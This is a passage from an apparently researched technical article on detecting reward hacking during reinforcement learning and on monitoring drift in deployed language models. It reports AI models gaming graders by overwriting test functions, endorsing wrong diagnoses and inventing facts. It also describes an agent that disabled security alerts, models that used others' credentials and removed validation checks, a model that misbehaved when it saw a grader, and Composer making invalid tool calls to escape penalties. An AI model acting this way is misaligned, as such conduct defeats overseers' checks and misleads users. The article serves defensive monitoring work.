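4. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.

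Two invented rollouts show the difference:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Shortcut | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

Both rollouts earn the full reward in training. The researchers flag as suspicious any score above the policy's average before reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested TRACE on loopholes they had planted. In one set of maths problems, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number. To identify which rollouts had used the disguised answer, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the policy still solved the problem.

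The TRACE score rose sharply when a policy began to hack and stayed low in a run on the same task without the loophole. Reasoning length and KL divergence changed similarly in both runs, so neither could show which policy was hacking. This agrees with the earlier calculation that learning and hacking can require the same amount of drift.

The researchers compared TRACE with a language-model judge that read the reasoning for signs of hacking. They measured both with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of flagged rollouts that are hacks with the share of hacks that the detector flags, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On the maths problems with the disguised answer, TRACE came close to 1, while a 72-billion-parameter judge levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems with a solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter judge scored less than 0.1.

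With the negative-number loophole, the policy reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of its final answer. A judge had little to flag in the reasoning, but the policy already gave negative answers when its reasoning was cut off early. The judge did better when Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced a plain hint with a calculation the policy had to work out, because the policy then wrote the calculation down. TRACE and judges may therefore catch different hacks.

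TRACE assumes that hacking takes less reasoning than solving the problem, which isn't always true. A policy can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question without relying on its reasoning, and a policy that has learned to solve easy problems without hacking may be able to answer long before its reasoning ends. The researchers suggest measuring this second effect on questions known to have no loophole. If the starting policy already hacks, the threshold will be too high. TRACE also can't assess a policy that writes no reasoning, which happened with their smallest model on one programming loophole. It also requires a lot of computation, since ten cuts with five answers at each add 50 answers per rollout.

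Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tested TRACE again and got lower scores. Its F1 was about 0.6 on programming and logic problems, and at most 0.53 early in maths training. The judges scored about 0.1 on programming, 0.4 on logic and at most 0.43 on maths. These tests concentrated on the period when hacking had appeared but didn't yet dominate. The original maths test started measuring only after the hacking policy's reward had overtaken the honest policy's, which may have made hacks easier to detect. The newer scores are probably a better guide to how TRACE would work as an early warning.

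Their own method compares the gradients of different rollouts. For each rollout, it calculates how the weights in five of the model's layers would change to make the reasoning more likely, then compresses that change into a short list of numbers called a *fingerprint*. An algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two clusters, and a reviewer (in the experiments, a strong language model) reads 16 rollouts from each cluster to decide which one contains the hacks.

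This method reached an F1 of around 0.8 on the programming and logic problems and detected hacking from the earliest maths checkpoints. Part of the advantage may come from the reviewer's labels, which TRACE and the judges didn't have. Detection worsened once hacks made up more than 90% of the rollouts, because the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. The variance alarm and the test for two peaks have a similar weakness.

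### A reward with several axes

Logging the components of a composite reward separately shows which aspect of an answer earned it. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a reward model that compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and scores them on three axes learned from preference data. The researchers describe the axes as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

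Their training method normalises the scores on each axis separately and then adds them together, so an axis can't dominate just because its scores vary more. To look for hacking, it goes back to the scores before normalisation and calculates each axis's share of the variance between answers:

share of an axis = variance on that axis ÷ sum of the variances on all axes

The three shares form the *variance profile*. Drift is the KL divergence of the current profile from the profile at the start of training, with the shares taking the place of probabilities:

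| Variance profile | Drift |
|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% (start) | 0 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.02 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.33 |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.51 |

This measure doesn't depend on the total variance, so if the variance on every axis halves, the profile stays the same and drift remains zero. Drift rises when variance becomes concentrated on one axis, which the researchers expect when a policy starts to exploit that axis. Once drift passes a threshold, a controller reduces the weight of the axes whose share has grown, increases the weight of those whose share has shrunk, and strengthens the KL penalty.

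The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without this controller. They measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy's answers to its own, after correcting for length. With the larger of two reward models, the controller changed this rate by at most 0.59 percentage points after one pass through the data. Its advantage was 3.67 points after three passes and 8.65 after five. By then, the policy trained without it had become worse, while the one trained with it had stayed within about half a point of its best result.

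These results show that the controller helped in long runs, but they don't measure how well the variance profile detects hacking, because Umer and colleagues didn't test it against labelled hacks. Their chart of healthy and hacked profiles is only a sketch. They also found that a very low threshold gave worse results than no controller. They explain that a policy can have good reasons to concentrate variance on one axis, and that correcting this too early removes real learning. A change in the profile is therefore not specific to hacking.

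In the last row of the table, every answer has become equally padded. The answers no longer differ on the verbosity axis, so its share of the variance falls to zero. Drift is high, but the controller's formula should now increase the weight of that axis. The same profile would appear if every answer had become equally good on that axis. If a hack raises the scores on all three axes together, the profile may not change at all.

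### Representations inside the reward model

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its *internal representation*, before reducing that list to one score. Answers with the same score can have very different representations. Beigi and colleagues' classifier, described earlier, used these representations to separate exploits from genuine answers.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, introduced an early method that looks for unusual representations instead of learning from labelled hacks. They trained a reward model to keep the information that predicts human preferences and discard as much of the rest as possible. In this model, over-optimised answers tended to lie far from the answers that the policy gave before reinforcement learning. The *Cluster Separation Index* measures this distance:

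1. Group the current policy's answers into clusters of similar representations and find the centre of each cluster.
2. Measure the distance from each centre to the nearest answer from the starting policy.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and add the results.

If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If 10 of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 8, the index rises to 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8, or 125. The index also grows with the number of answers, so a developer needs to use the same number each time for the values to be comparable.

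In a run where the policy trained on an ordinary reward model's scores, the index, which the researchers calculated from InfoRM's representations, jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. They found that answers that looked unusual in an ordinary reward model's own representations were only weakly related to over-optimisation, so a developer can't apply the index to just any reward model. They also note that the index reacts with a delay and requires running the policy on a separate set of test prompts.

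A later paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), simplifies the measurement by using the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how widely the starting policy's answers normally vary in each direction. A distance of 3 is ordinary in a direction where answers vary a lot but unusual in one where they barely vary. Assuming that the representations are roughly normally distributed, the method calculates how likely such a distance would be for the starting policy and flags answers with a probability below 1%. About 3 in 300 answers should be flagged by chance, so a much higher number shows that the answers have changed.

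Miao, Ding and colleagues tested this with four language models and 15 datasets. The flagged share was low early in training, then rose sharply as unusual answers appeared. Among the trained policies' answers, those that GPT-4 identified as hacks had much larger distances than the rest. Ordinary Euclidean distance didn't separate the two groups clearly. In an ordinary reward model, unusual answers again didn't reliably indicate hacking. This is consistent with the result from Beigi and colleagues, because a classifier can learn a difference from labelled examples even when the hacks aren't unusual overall.

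The evidence is strongest for conspicuous hacks, since GPT-4 was instructed to look for excessive caution, answers that missed the point, and long or repetitive text. Like KL divergence, the distance measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, though it ignores many changes that don't affect human preferences. A legitimate new skill might therefore stand out more than a hack that resembles the starting policy's good answers. The method would need separate testing on long reasoning runs, where a successful policy may write answers very different from those it started with.

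### Judges and activation probes

A developer can look for hacking directly by giving a language-model judge a rollout and a description of suspicious behaviour. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that looks for hacking in the policy's internal activations while the policy writes. Probes take little compute to run, but they have to be trained on labelled examples. A judge needs only instructions, though each check requires another call to a large model.

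In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested both kinds of monitor during training. They built three environments in which Qwen3-4B learned to hack without prompting or preparatory fine-tuning:

| Environment | Reward | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the function that runs the tests |
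| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the answer is otherwise wrong | Accept the patient's mistaken diagnosis |
| Biographies | Points for detail, accuracy and quality | Add many invented facts |

They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. Most of the tests used the programming environment, where a run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers or if the rate of correct answers fell below half its starting value. The policy produced no chain of thought, so TRACE would not have worked here.

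The simplest approach was to subtract points whenever the monitor flagged a rollout. Most runs still ended in hacking, whether the monitor was a probe trained on data from other tasks or Qwen3-235B acting as judge. The researchers then simulated imperfect monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at preserving programming performance. Accuracy on stored examples is therefore a poor way to choose a monitor for training.

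The rewards help explain what accuracy a simulated monitor needs. Suppose the penalty is 3 points, every solution compiles, and the monitor is correct with probability *a* for hacks and honest attempts alike. A successful hack then earns 3.5 − 3*a* points on average. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability *s*, it earns 0.5 + 3*s* − 3(1 − *a*). With 90% accuracy and a 35% success rate, hacking earns 0.8 points and honest work earns 1.25, as Wong, Engels and Nanda calculate. With 70% accuracy, the same formula gives 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for honest work, so a penalty of this size wouldn't reliably discourage hacking. Honest work earns more only when

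*a* > 1 − *s* ÷ 2

With a success rate of 20%, the monitor must be more than 90% accurate. At 50%, it needs only 75%.

Easier problems reduced hacking in the experiments. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended in hacking when the policy could initially solve 20% of the training problems, compared with six of ten when it could solve 49%. A difference this large in that direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier problems, which is stronger evidence. Extending the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps changed the results little, so the benefit wasn't just a short delay.

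Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when training started with easy prompts. This doesn't conflict with the result from Wong, Engels and Nanda, who replaced hard problems with easier ones, because Deng and colleagues changed only the order of the prompts.

Probes trained on examples of the specific hack worked much better. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier report on the same programming environment, describes a probe trained on hacked and honest solutions to similar problems. With a penalty based on this probe, none of three runs ended in hacking, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy allowed hacking in one of three runs. In the later experiments, a probe trained on the same environment also suppressed hacking. However, developers can train such a probe only after finding examples of the hack, so it offers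 less protection against an unknown one.

In the other two environments, Wong, Engels and Nanda combined several changes. They set the monitors to flag more rollouts, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. For probes, they discarded flagged rollouts instead of subtracting points. In medical chat, the hacking rate fell by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, hacking fell by 86 points with the judge but only 9 with the probe. The probe had detected 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during the run.

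All these results come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers already knew about. A large production run may contain several hacks that nobody has described to the judge.

### Monitors for observing and monitors for training

A developer can log a monitor's verdicts without using them in training, or can train on them by lowering the reward of flagged rollouts or leaving those rollouts out of the update. A monitor whose verdicts enter the reward can become less accurate during training.

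A monitor that only observes keeps its evidence independent of the reward. If hidden tests play no part in training, a growing gap between visible and hidden test results remains a useful warning. The developer can then stop the run, read the flagged rollouts and repair the grader, for example by moving the test files out of the policy's reach. A monitor can also help find an unknown loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues divided rollouts into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and it found that the problem number contained the disguised answer. Developers can also keep using an observing monitor on live traffic after release.

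But observation alone doesn't prevent hacking. If the developer can't repair the grader, as may happen when the reward comes from human preferences, the policy will keep earning points for the hack until someone stops the run. This is the main reason to use a monitor in training. In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty based on the true labels kept hacking close to zero, and the resulting model solved more programming problems than one trained without the loophole. Discarding the hacked rollouts worked almost as well, with a hacking rate of 0.9%. Real monitors make mistakes, which can penalise good answers. In the same experiments, penalising the rollouts that an inaccurate monitor flagged reduced programming performance more than discarding them did.

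Several methods described above can be used either to detect hacking or to train against it. Miao, Ding and colleagues use their distance measure both as a warning and as a penalty during training, and report better answers with the penalty. Wang, Pham and colleagues use fingerprints to choose which of a model's own answers to fine-tune it on, which reduced hacking and improved performance on the intended task. In both cases, the measure becomes part of what training optimises, so it no longer provides independent evidence about the result. Repeatedly choosing between checkpoints by their hidden-test scores also weakens those scores as evidence, though less severely, because the chosen checkpoint may have done well on those tests by luck.

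A developer can use one monitor in training and keep another out of it. Wong, Engels and Nanda found signs that different judges share weaknesses, so hidden tests are a better choice for the second monitor than another judge. For example, a judge could screen every rollout during training while the developer runs hidden tests on 300 passing rollouts at each checkpoint and reads the ones that fail.

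## Detecting drift in a deployed model whose weights do not change

Once a developer releases a model with fixed weights, rewards no longer change it. The model can't learn a new hack from its users, and policy drift measured from the released version stays at zero. Its measured behaviour can still shift, because the contents of the prompt, the software that runs the model and the judge that usually scores its answers can all change after release. Customers who use the model through an API can't be sure that the weights haven't changed too.

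### Four causes of apparent drift

Suppose a judge flags 1% of a model's conversations as suspicious one month and 1.5% the next.

The requests may have changed, which is *input drift*. If 10% of conversations are about coding and the judge flags 5.5% of them, while it flags 0.5% of the rest, the overall rate is 1%. If coding grows to 20% of conversations, the overall rate rises to 1.5%, even though the model behaves the same in both categories. A developer can check for this by calculating the flag rate in each category and averaging the rates using last month's mix, which here gives 1% again. The categories should account for prompt length, because longer prompts can lower the quality of a model's answers, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out.

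The *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions), the tools or the default settings may have changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes of this kind in its coding product. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort. It had also introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. Finally, it had added a line to the system prompt instructing the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that line. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop.

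The provider may have replaced the model or changed the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. The company's tests missed it, partly because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

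The judge may also have changed. If it is a language model behind an API, its provider can update it, and a small edit to its instructions can also change the flag rate. A developer can check by having the judge rescore a stored set of old conversations. If it used to flag 50 of 1,000 and now flags 75, the change in the judge alone could explain the higher flag rate in live traffic. The developer can prevent this by using a *frozen judge*, which keeps the same weights, instructions and sampling settings, preferably on hardware they control. If the judge has to be replaced, the developer can score the same sample with both the old and new judges to measure how much they differ.

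The other main check is a fixed set of prompts that the developer reruns on a schedule. Sending them both through the whole product and straight to the model helps locate the cause:

| What changed | Fixed prompts through the product | Fixed prompts straight to the model | Stored answers scored again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Same | Same | Same |
| System prompt, tools or settings | Different | Same | Same |
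| Model or the software that runs it | Different | Different | Same |
| Judge | Different | Different | Different |

Here "different" means differing by more than the usual noise. Several things can change at once, so it makes sense to check the judge first.

The Claude Code problems didn't affect Anthropic's API, so prompts sent straight to the model would not have revealed them. Short test conversations in the product would also have missed the bug in idle sessions. Some of the fixed tests should therefore imitate long sessions with pauses. *Evaluation Blindness* says that alerts that count failed requests don't help with this kind of drift, and estimates that teams take from a day to several weeks to notice it.

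### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

Researchers began rerunning fixed prompts on ChatGPT soon after its release. *ChatLog* (2023) describes daily and monthly reruns of questions from 21 benchmarks. The best-known study from that period, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the GPT-4 results changed a great deal:

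| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime, accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Opinion survey, share of questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming, share of answers that passed as returned | 52% | 10% |
| The same, after removing text that isn't code | 52% | 70% |
| US medical exam, accuracy | 86.6% | 82.4% |

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers took it to prove. They were responding to an earlier version of the study, which tested only prime numbers and didn't check whether the code was correct once the extra text was removed. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", a change that looks like a collapse in ability on a test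 made up only of primes.

The figures in the table come from a revised version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on that set, but the March version scored 84%. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. The March version may have answered "composite" for numbers with small factors and "prime" for the rest.

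Most of the drop came from the June version not following the prompt's instruction to reason step by step. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6%. The June version had stopped using step-by-step reasoning, which had helped, but this doesn't show that it no longer could. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself says it is very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

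The June version of GPT-4 could break software that companies had built on the model, even though its code was more often correct. It put formatting marks around the code, so a program that ran the answer unedited would fail.

The study is weaker evidence about silent replacements, because Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered separately. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) nevertheless cites it for changes that occurred without a new version name.

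Two of the study's methods remain useful. One is to count how many individual answers change. On the medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9% of its answers changed, because corrections nearly offset new mistakes. The other is to run the same version twice to measure random variation. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its survey answers between March and June. Two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

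### Comparing two periods

A drift test compares recent measurements with those from a reference period to see whether chance could explain the difference. According to *The Dice Roll Method*, industry tools mostly rely on two measures. For continuous quantities such as answer length, they use the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. At each length, the test compares the share of answers up to that length in the two periods, and its result is the largest gap between the shares. If 50% of answers used to be under 200 tokens and only 38% are now, the result is at least 0.12. With 1,000 answers in each period, a gap above about 0.06 occurs by chance less than 5% of the time.

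For categories, the tools use the *Population Stability Index*:

index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × log(new share ÷ old share)

The population stability index equals the KL divergence from the old shares of each response type to the new ones, plus the KL divergence in the other direction. Suppose a model used to answer 80% of requests, refuse 10% and ask for more information in 10%. If it now answers 70% and refuses 20%, the index is about 0.08. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable, so this doubling of refusals would go unnoticed. A developer who cares about refusals should track them separately.

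A *permutation test* works with almost any measure. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used one to find out whether providers were changing the models behind their APIs:

1. Send the same prompt, the single letter "x", several times in each period. Record the log-probabilities that the API returns for the most likely first tokens of the answer.
2. Average each token's log-probability within each period.
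3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all tokens.
4. Pool the responses from both periods, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and repeat the calculation. Do this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

The random splits are necessary because log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, for example when other requests share the server. Suppose one token's log-probabilities are −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1 in the first period and −1.5, −1.6 and −1.7 in the second. The averages differ by 0.6. There are 20 ways to split six values into two groups of three, and two of them give a difference that large, so the p-value is 0.1. With ten responses per period and still no overlap between the periods, the p-value would be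 about 0.00001.

The researchers slightly altered small open models and compared how well the log-probability method and rerunning 100 algebra questions detected the changes. On a scale where 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means guessing, the log-probability method scored 0.915 and the algebra questions 0.878. At the prices the researchers assumed, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the log-probability method and $332 with the algebra questions.

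They then checked 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish whether a change came from a new model or from new hardware or software.

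Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that needs only the text of the answer. The method looks for prompts that leave the model almost evenly split between two first tokens. Even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most likely token, such prompts sometimes produce one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that only one of them appears.

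The researchers tracked 53 endpoints this way for 23 days, usually with five prompts, each sampled three times a day. They found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which said the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

Both methods detect harmless changes as well as harmful ones. They are most useful as a lightweight, frequent check that helps the developer decide when to run the full prompt set.

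### Adding up small deviations

A small, lasting rise can stay within the normal range every day. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, detects such a rise by adding up the daily deviations. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and it works as follows:

*z* = (today's flags − expected flags) ÷ standard deviation

today's sum = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's sum + *z* − allowance)

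Subtracting the allowance, here 0.5, every day keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. The allowance is usually half the shift the developer wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. The sum never goes below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later rise. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold, here 5.

Suppose the developer samples 1,000 conversations a day and the judge normally flags 1% of them. The expected number is 10, and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.15. If the true rate rises to 1.5%, the average day has 15 flags, which is 1.59 standard deviations above normal. After subtracting the allowance, the sum grows by about 1.09 a day and passes 5 after about five days. An invented example shows the calculation:

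| Day | Flags | *z* | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1.59 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.64 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 18 | 2.54 | 3.27 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.95 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 17 | 2.22 | 5.45 |

The usual alternative is a *three-sigma limit*, which triggers when a single day's count is more than three standard deviations above normal. Here that means at least 20 flags, and no day in the table is near that number. At the new rate, about 12% of days have 20 or more flags, so the limit would take about eight days to trigger on average.

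The cumulative sum's advantage is greater for smaller shifts. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, the cumulative sum with these settings takes an average of 38 days to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while the three-sigma limit takes 155. For a shift of three standard deviations, the three-sigma limit is slightly faster, averaging 2 days against 2.57, so a developer may want to use both.

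The last day the sum was zero also gives a rough date for the change, which the developer can compare with recent updates. The sum can't identify the cause, because a shift towards coding requests that raised the flag rate from 1% to 1.5% would trigger the same alarm as a new model that raised it by the same amount.

### False alarms

When nothing has changed, the cumulative sum gives a false alarm once every 465 days on average, and the three-sigma limit once every 370, according to JMP's figures. These figures assume normally distributed data and a known baseline.

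Unusually high counts of rare flags are more common than a normal distribution predicts. In the example, a day with 20 or more flags should occur by chance about once every 300 days, whereas a normal distribution predicts once every 740 days for an upper limit alone.

Errors in the baseline can matter even more. If the developer estimates the normal rate from ten days of data, the estimate will typically be off by about one flag a day, or 0.32 standard deviations. According to JMP, a constant shift of 0.25 standard deviations cuts the average time to an alarm from 465 days to 139, so a baseline that is too low by that much would more than triple the rate of false alarms.

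Watching more metrics produces more false alarms. With 20 independent metrics, each with a false alarm every 465 days, the developer gets one about every 23 days. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer for each metric, which offsets the increase. In the example, the higher threshold delays detection by slightly less than three days. Metrics are rarely independent, though. A change that shortens every answer may also affect refusals and formatting, so several alarms on one day may have the same cause.

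The hourly log-probability checks covered almost 43 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 comparisons. If the results were normally distributed, a three-sigma limit would have produced about 500 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues therefore required a result to be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and to meet a minimum absolute size. This strict rule produces few false alarms but misses small changes.

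With large samples, it also helps to set a minimum size for the gap that triggers an alarm. With 100,000 answers in each period, a gap of less than 0.01 can be statistically significant in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, even if no user would notice it. After an alarm, a developer can read some of the flagged conversations and repeat the measurement on new ones, since a chance result will probably not recur.

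### How OpenAI measures changes in behaviour

In a post on measuring alignment that discusses its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI describes several complementary measurements. During reinforcement learning, it tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour at different training steps, which helps it decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This can reveal a hack while training is still making it more common, which no check on a fixed model can do.

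OpenAI also monitors the models that its own staff use. In one case, an agent disabled security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to monitoring notifications. The monitoring covers real tasks, but OpenAI lists several limits. Users, tasks and settings change, which makes models hard to compare. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors can miss them. Safeguards that block an action also prevent OpenAI from learning what the model would have done next. The work of OpenAI's researchers may not resemble that of other users.

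To make comparisons fairer, OpenAI takes a fixed set of production conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. For tasks with tools, another language model simulates the tool responses, using a snapshot of the code repository and a record of the original calls. Every model starts from the same input, so input drift cannot explain any difference between them. A developer could also rerun the same set every month on a single deployed model.

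The simulated responses can contain inconsistencies that reveal the environment to be artificial, and a model that detects them may behave differently. A better simulator could also change the results even if the model stays the same, so a developer who uses the method to detect drift should freeze the simulator along with the judge.

### Hacks that routine traffic can miss

Change detection can't find a hack that the model learned in training and uses at a constant rate after release, because the baseline already includes the hack. Rlwatch's variance alarm can have the same problem.

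The rate may also be low because the hack needs particular conditions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The two behaviours look the same as long as the coin stays there.

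An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the presence of a grader can be such a condition. According to Astral Codex Ten, Richard Qi and colleagues reported in August 2026 that they had trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including flawed and impossible tasks. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated on benchmarks and used hacks to get around tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, refusing, for example, to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

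This differs from a 2025 result, also described by Astral Codex Ten, in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Routine monitoring would have a good chance of catching such general misbehaviour, but it could easily miss a model like Hacker Opus, because few ordinary conversations mention a grader. The account of Hacker Opus gives no misbehaviour rates, and the researchers chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how common this pattern is in released models.

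Suppose a grader is visible in 0.1% of conversations and the model hacks in half of those. Daily samples of 1,000 conversations would then include an average of one hack every two days. Even if the judge catches them all, the flag rate rises only from 1% to 1.05%, or 0.16 standard deviations. This is well below the allowance of 0.5, so the cumulative sum would tend to return to zero. If the developer instead sampled 1,000 conversations with a visible grader, about 500 would contain the hack.

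Input drift can also expose such a hack. If a customer starts using the model for automatically scored tasks, the hack may first appear months after release, even though the weights have not changed.

A developer can test for this by including pairs of prompts in the fixed set, where each pair gives the same task with and without a visible grader. A large difference in misbehaviour would show that the model responds to grading. The version without a grader must not look like a test in some other way. OpenAI reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models even when the rate of misbehaviour in them did not match the rate in production.

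Fixed prompts cover only the conditions that someone has thought of. To find others, OpenAI uses agents that modify tasks and environments, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns such findings into fixed tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents that pre-release auditing had not led it to expect such severe misalignment. It has since added a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going beyond the permitted targets.

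## Deployed models that are retrained: three cases

Some developers keep training a model after release, so changes in its weights can also explain changes in its behaviour. *Position* (2026) argues for this practice because many deployed systems receive feedback that could serve as a reward, and a developer who ignores it gives up performance indefinitely. The cases below span very different timescales. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, can replace its model every five hours. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the "goblin" habit in OpenAI's models grew over several generations.

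### What moves when training continues

The policy changes with every update. The users change too, as new people arrive and experienced ones bring harder tasks. If the reward comes from users' reactions, the users are also part of the grader, so the same answer can score lower once they tire of its style. The software that converts clicks and edits into a reward may also change.

If users of a coding assistant keep more of its edits after an update, the cause may be a different mix of users or tasks rather than a better model.

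An *A/B test* can rule out this explanation. The developer randomly assigns users to the old or the new version during the same period, so both versions get a similar mix of people and tasks. But the test doesn't show whether kept edits are a good measure of quality. If the new version makes trivial edits that nobody bothers to undo, both the reward and the test result improve.

Live feedback also makes reward variance harder to interpret. A live request usually gets one answer from one version of the model, so the developer has no group of rollouts from which to measure within-prompt variance directly. The developer also cannot measure grader noise by scoring the same answer twice, because the user reacts to it only once. That leaves batch variance, which mixes differences between requests, users and answers.

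### Cursor's coding agent

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, on the responses of live users. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the current policy. Cursor doesn't publish the reward formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes.

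An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and it doesn't specify whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. Jackson and colleagues write that the training objective is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress. A rough calculation shows why. If users keep 80% of edits, a relative gain of 2.28% raises this by 1.8 points, to 81.8%. With 1,000 edits from each version, the standard error of the difference is also about 1.8 points, so the gain would be hard to distinguish from noise. With 100,000 from each, the standard error falls to about 0.18 points.

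Two reward hacks appeared during this training. The first involved tool calls, such as requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The policy gradient can cause this without any plan on the model's part. A discarded example adds nothing to the update, just like an example with an advantage of zero. On a hard task, most honest attempts have negative advantages, so the updates make them less likely. Broken calls are discarded and so avoid this penalty, and they take up a growing share of the probability.

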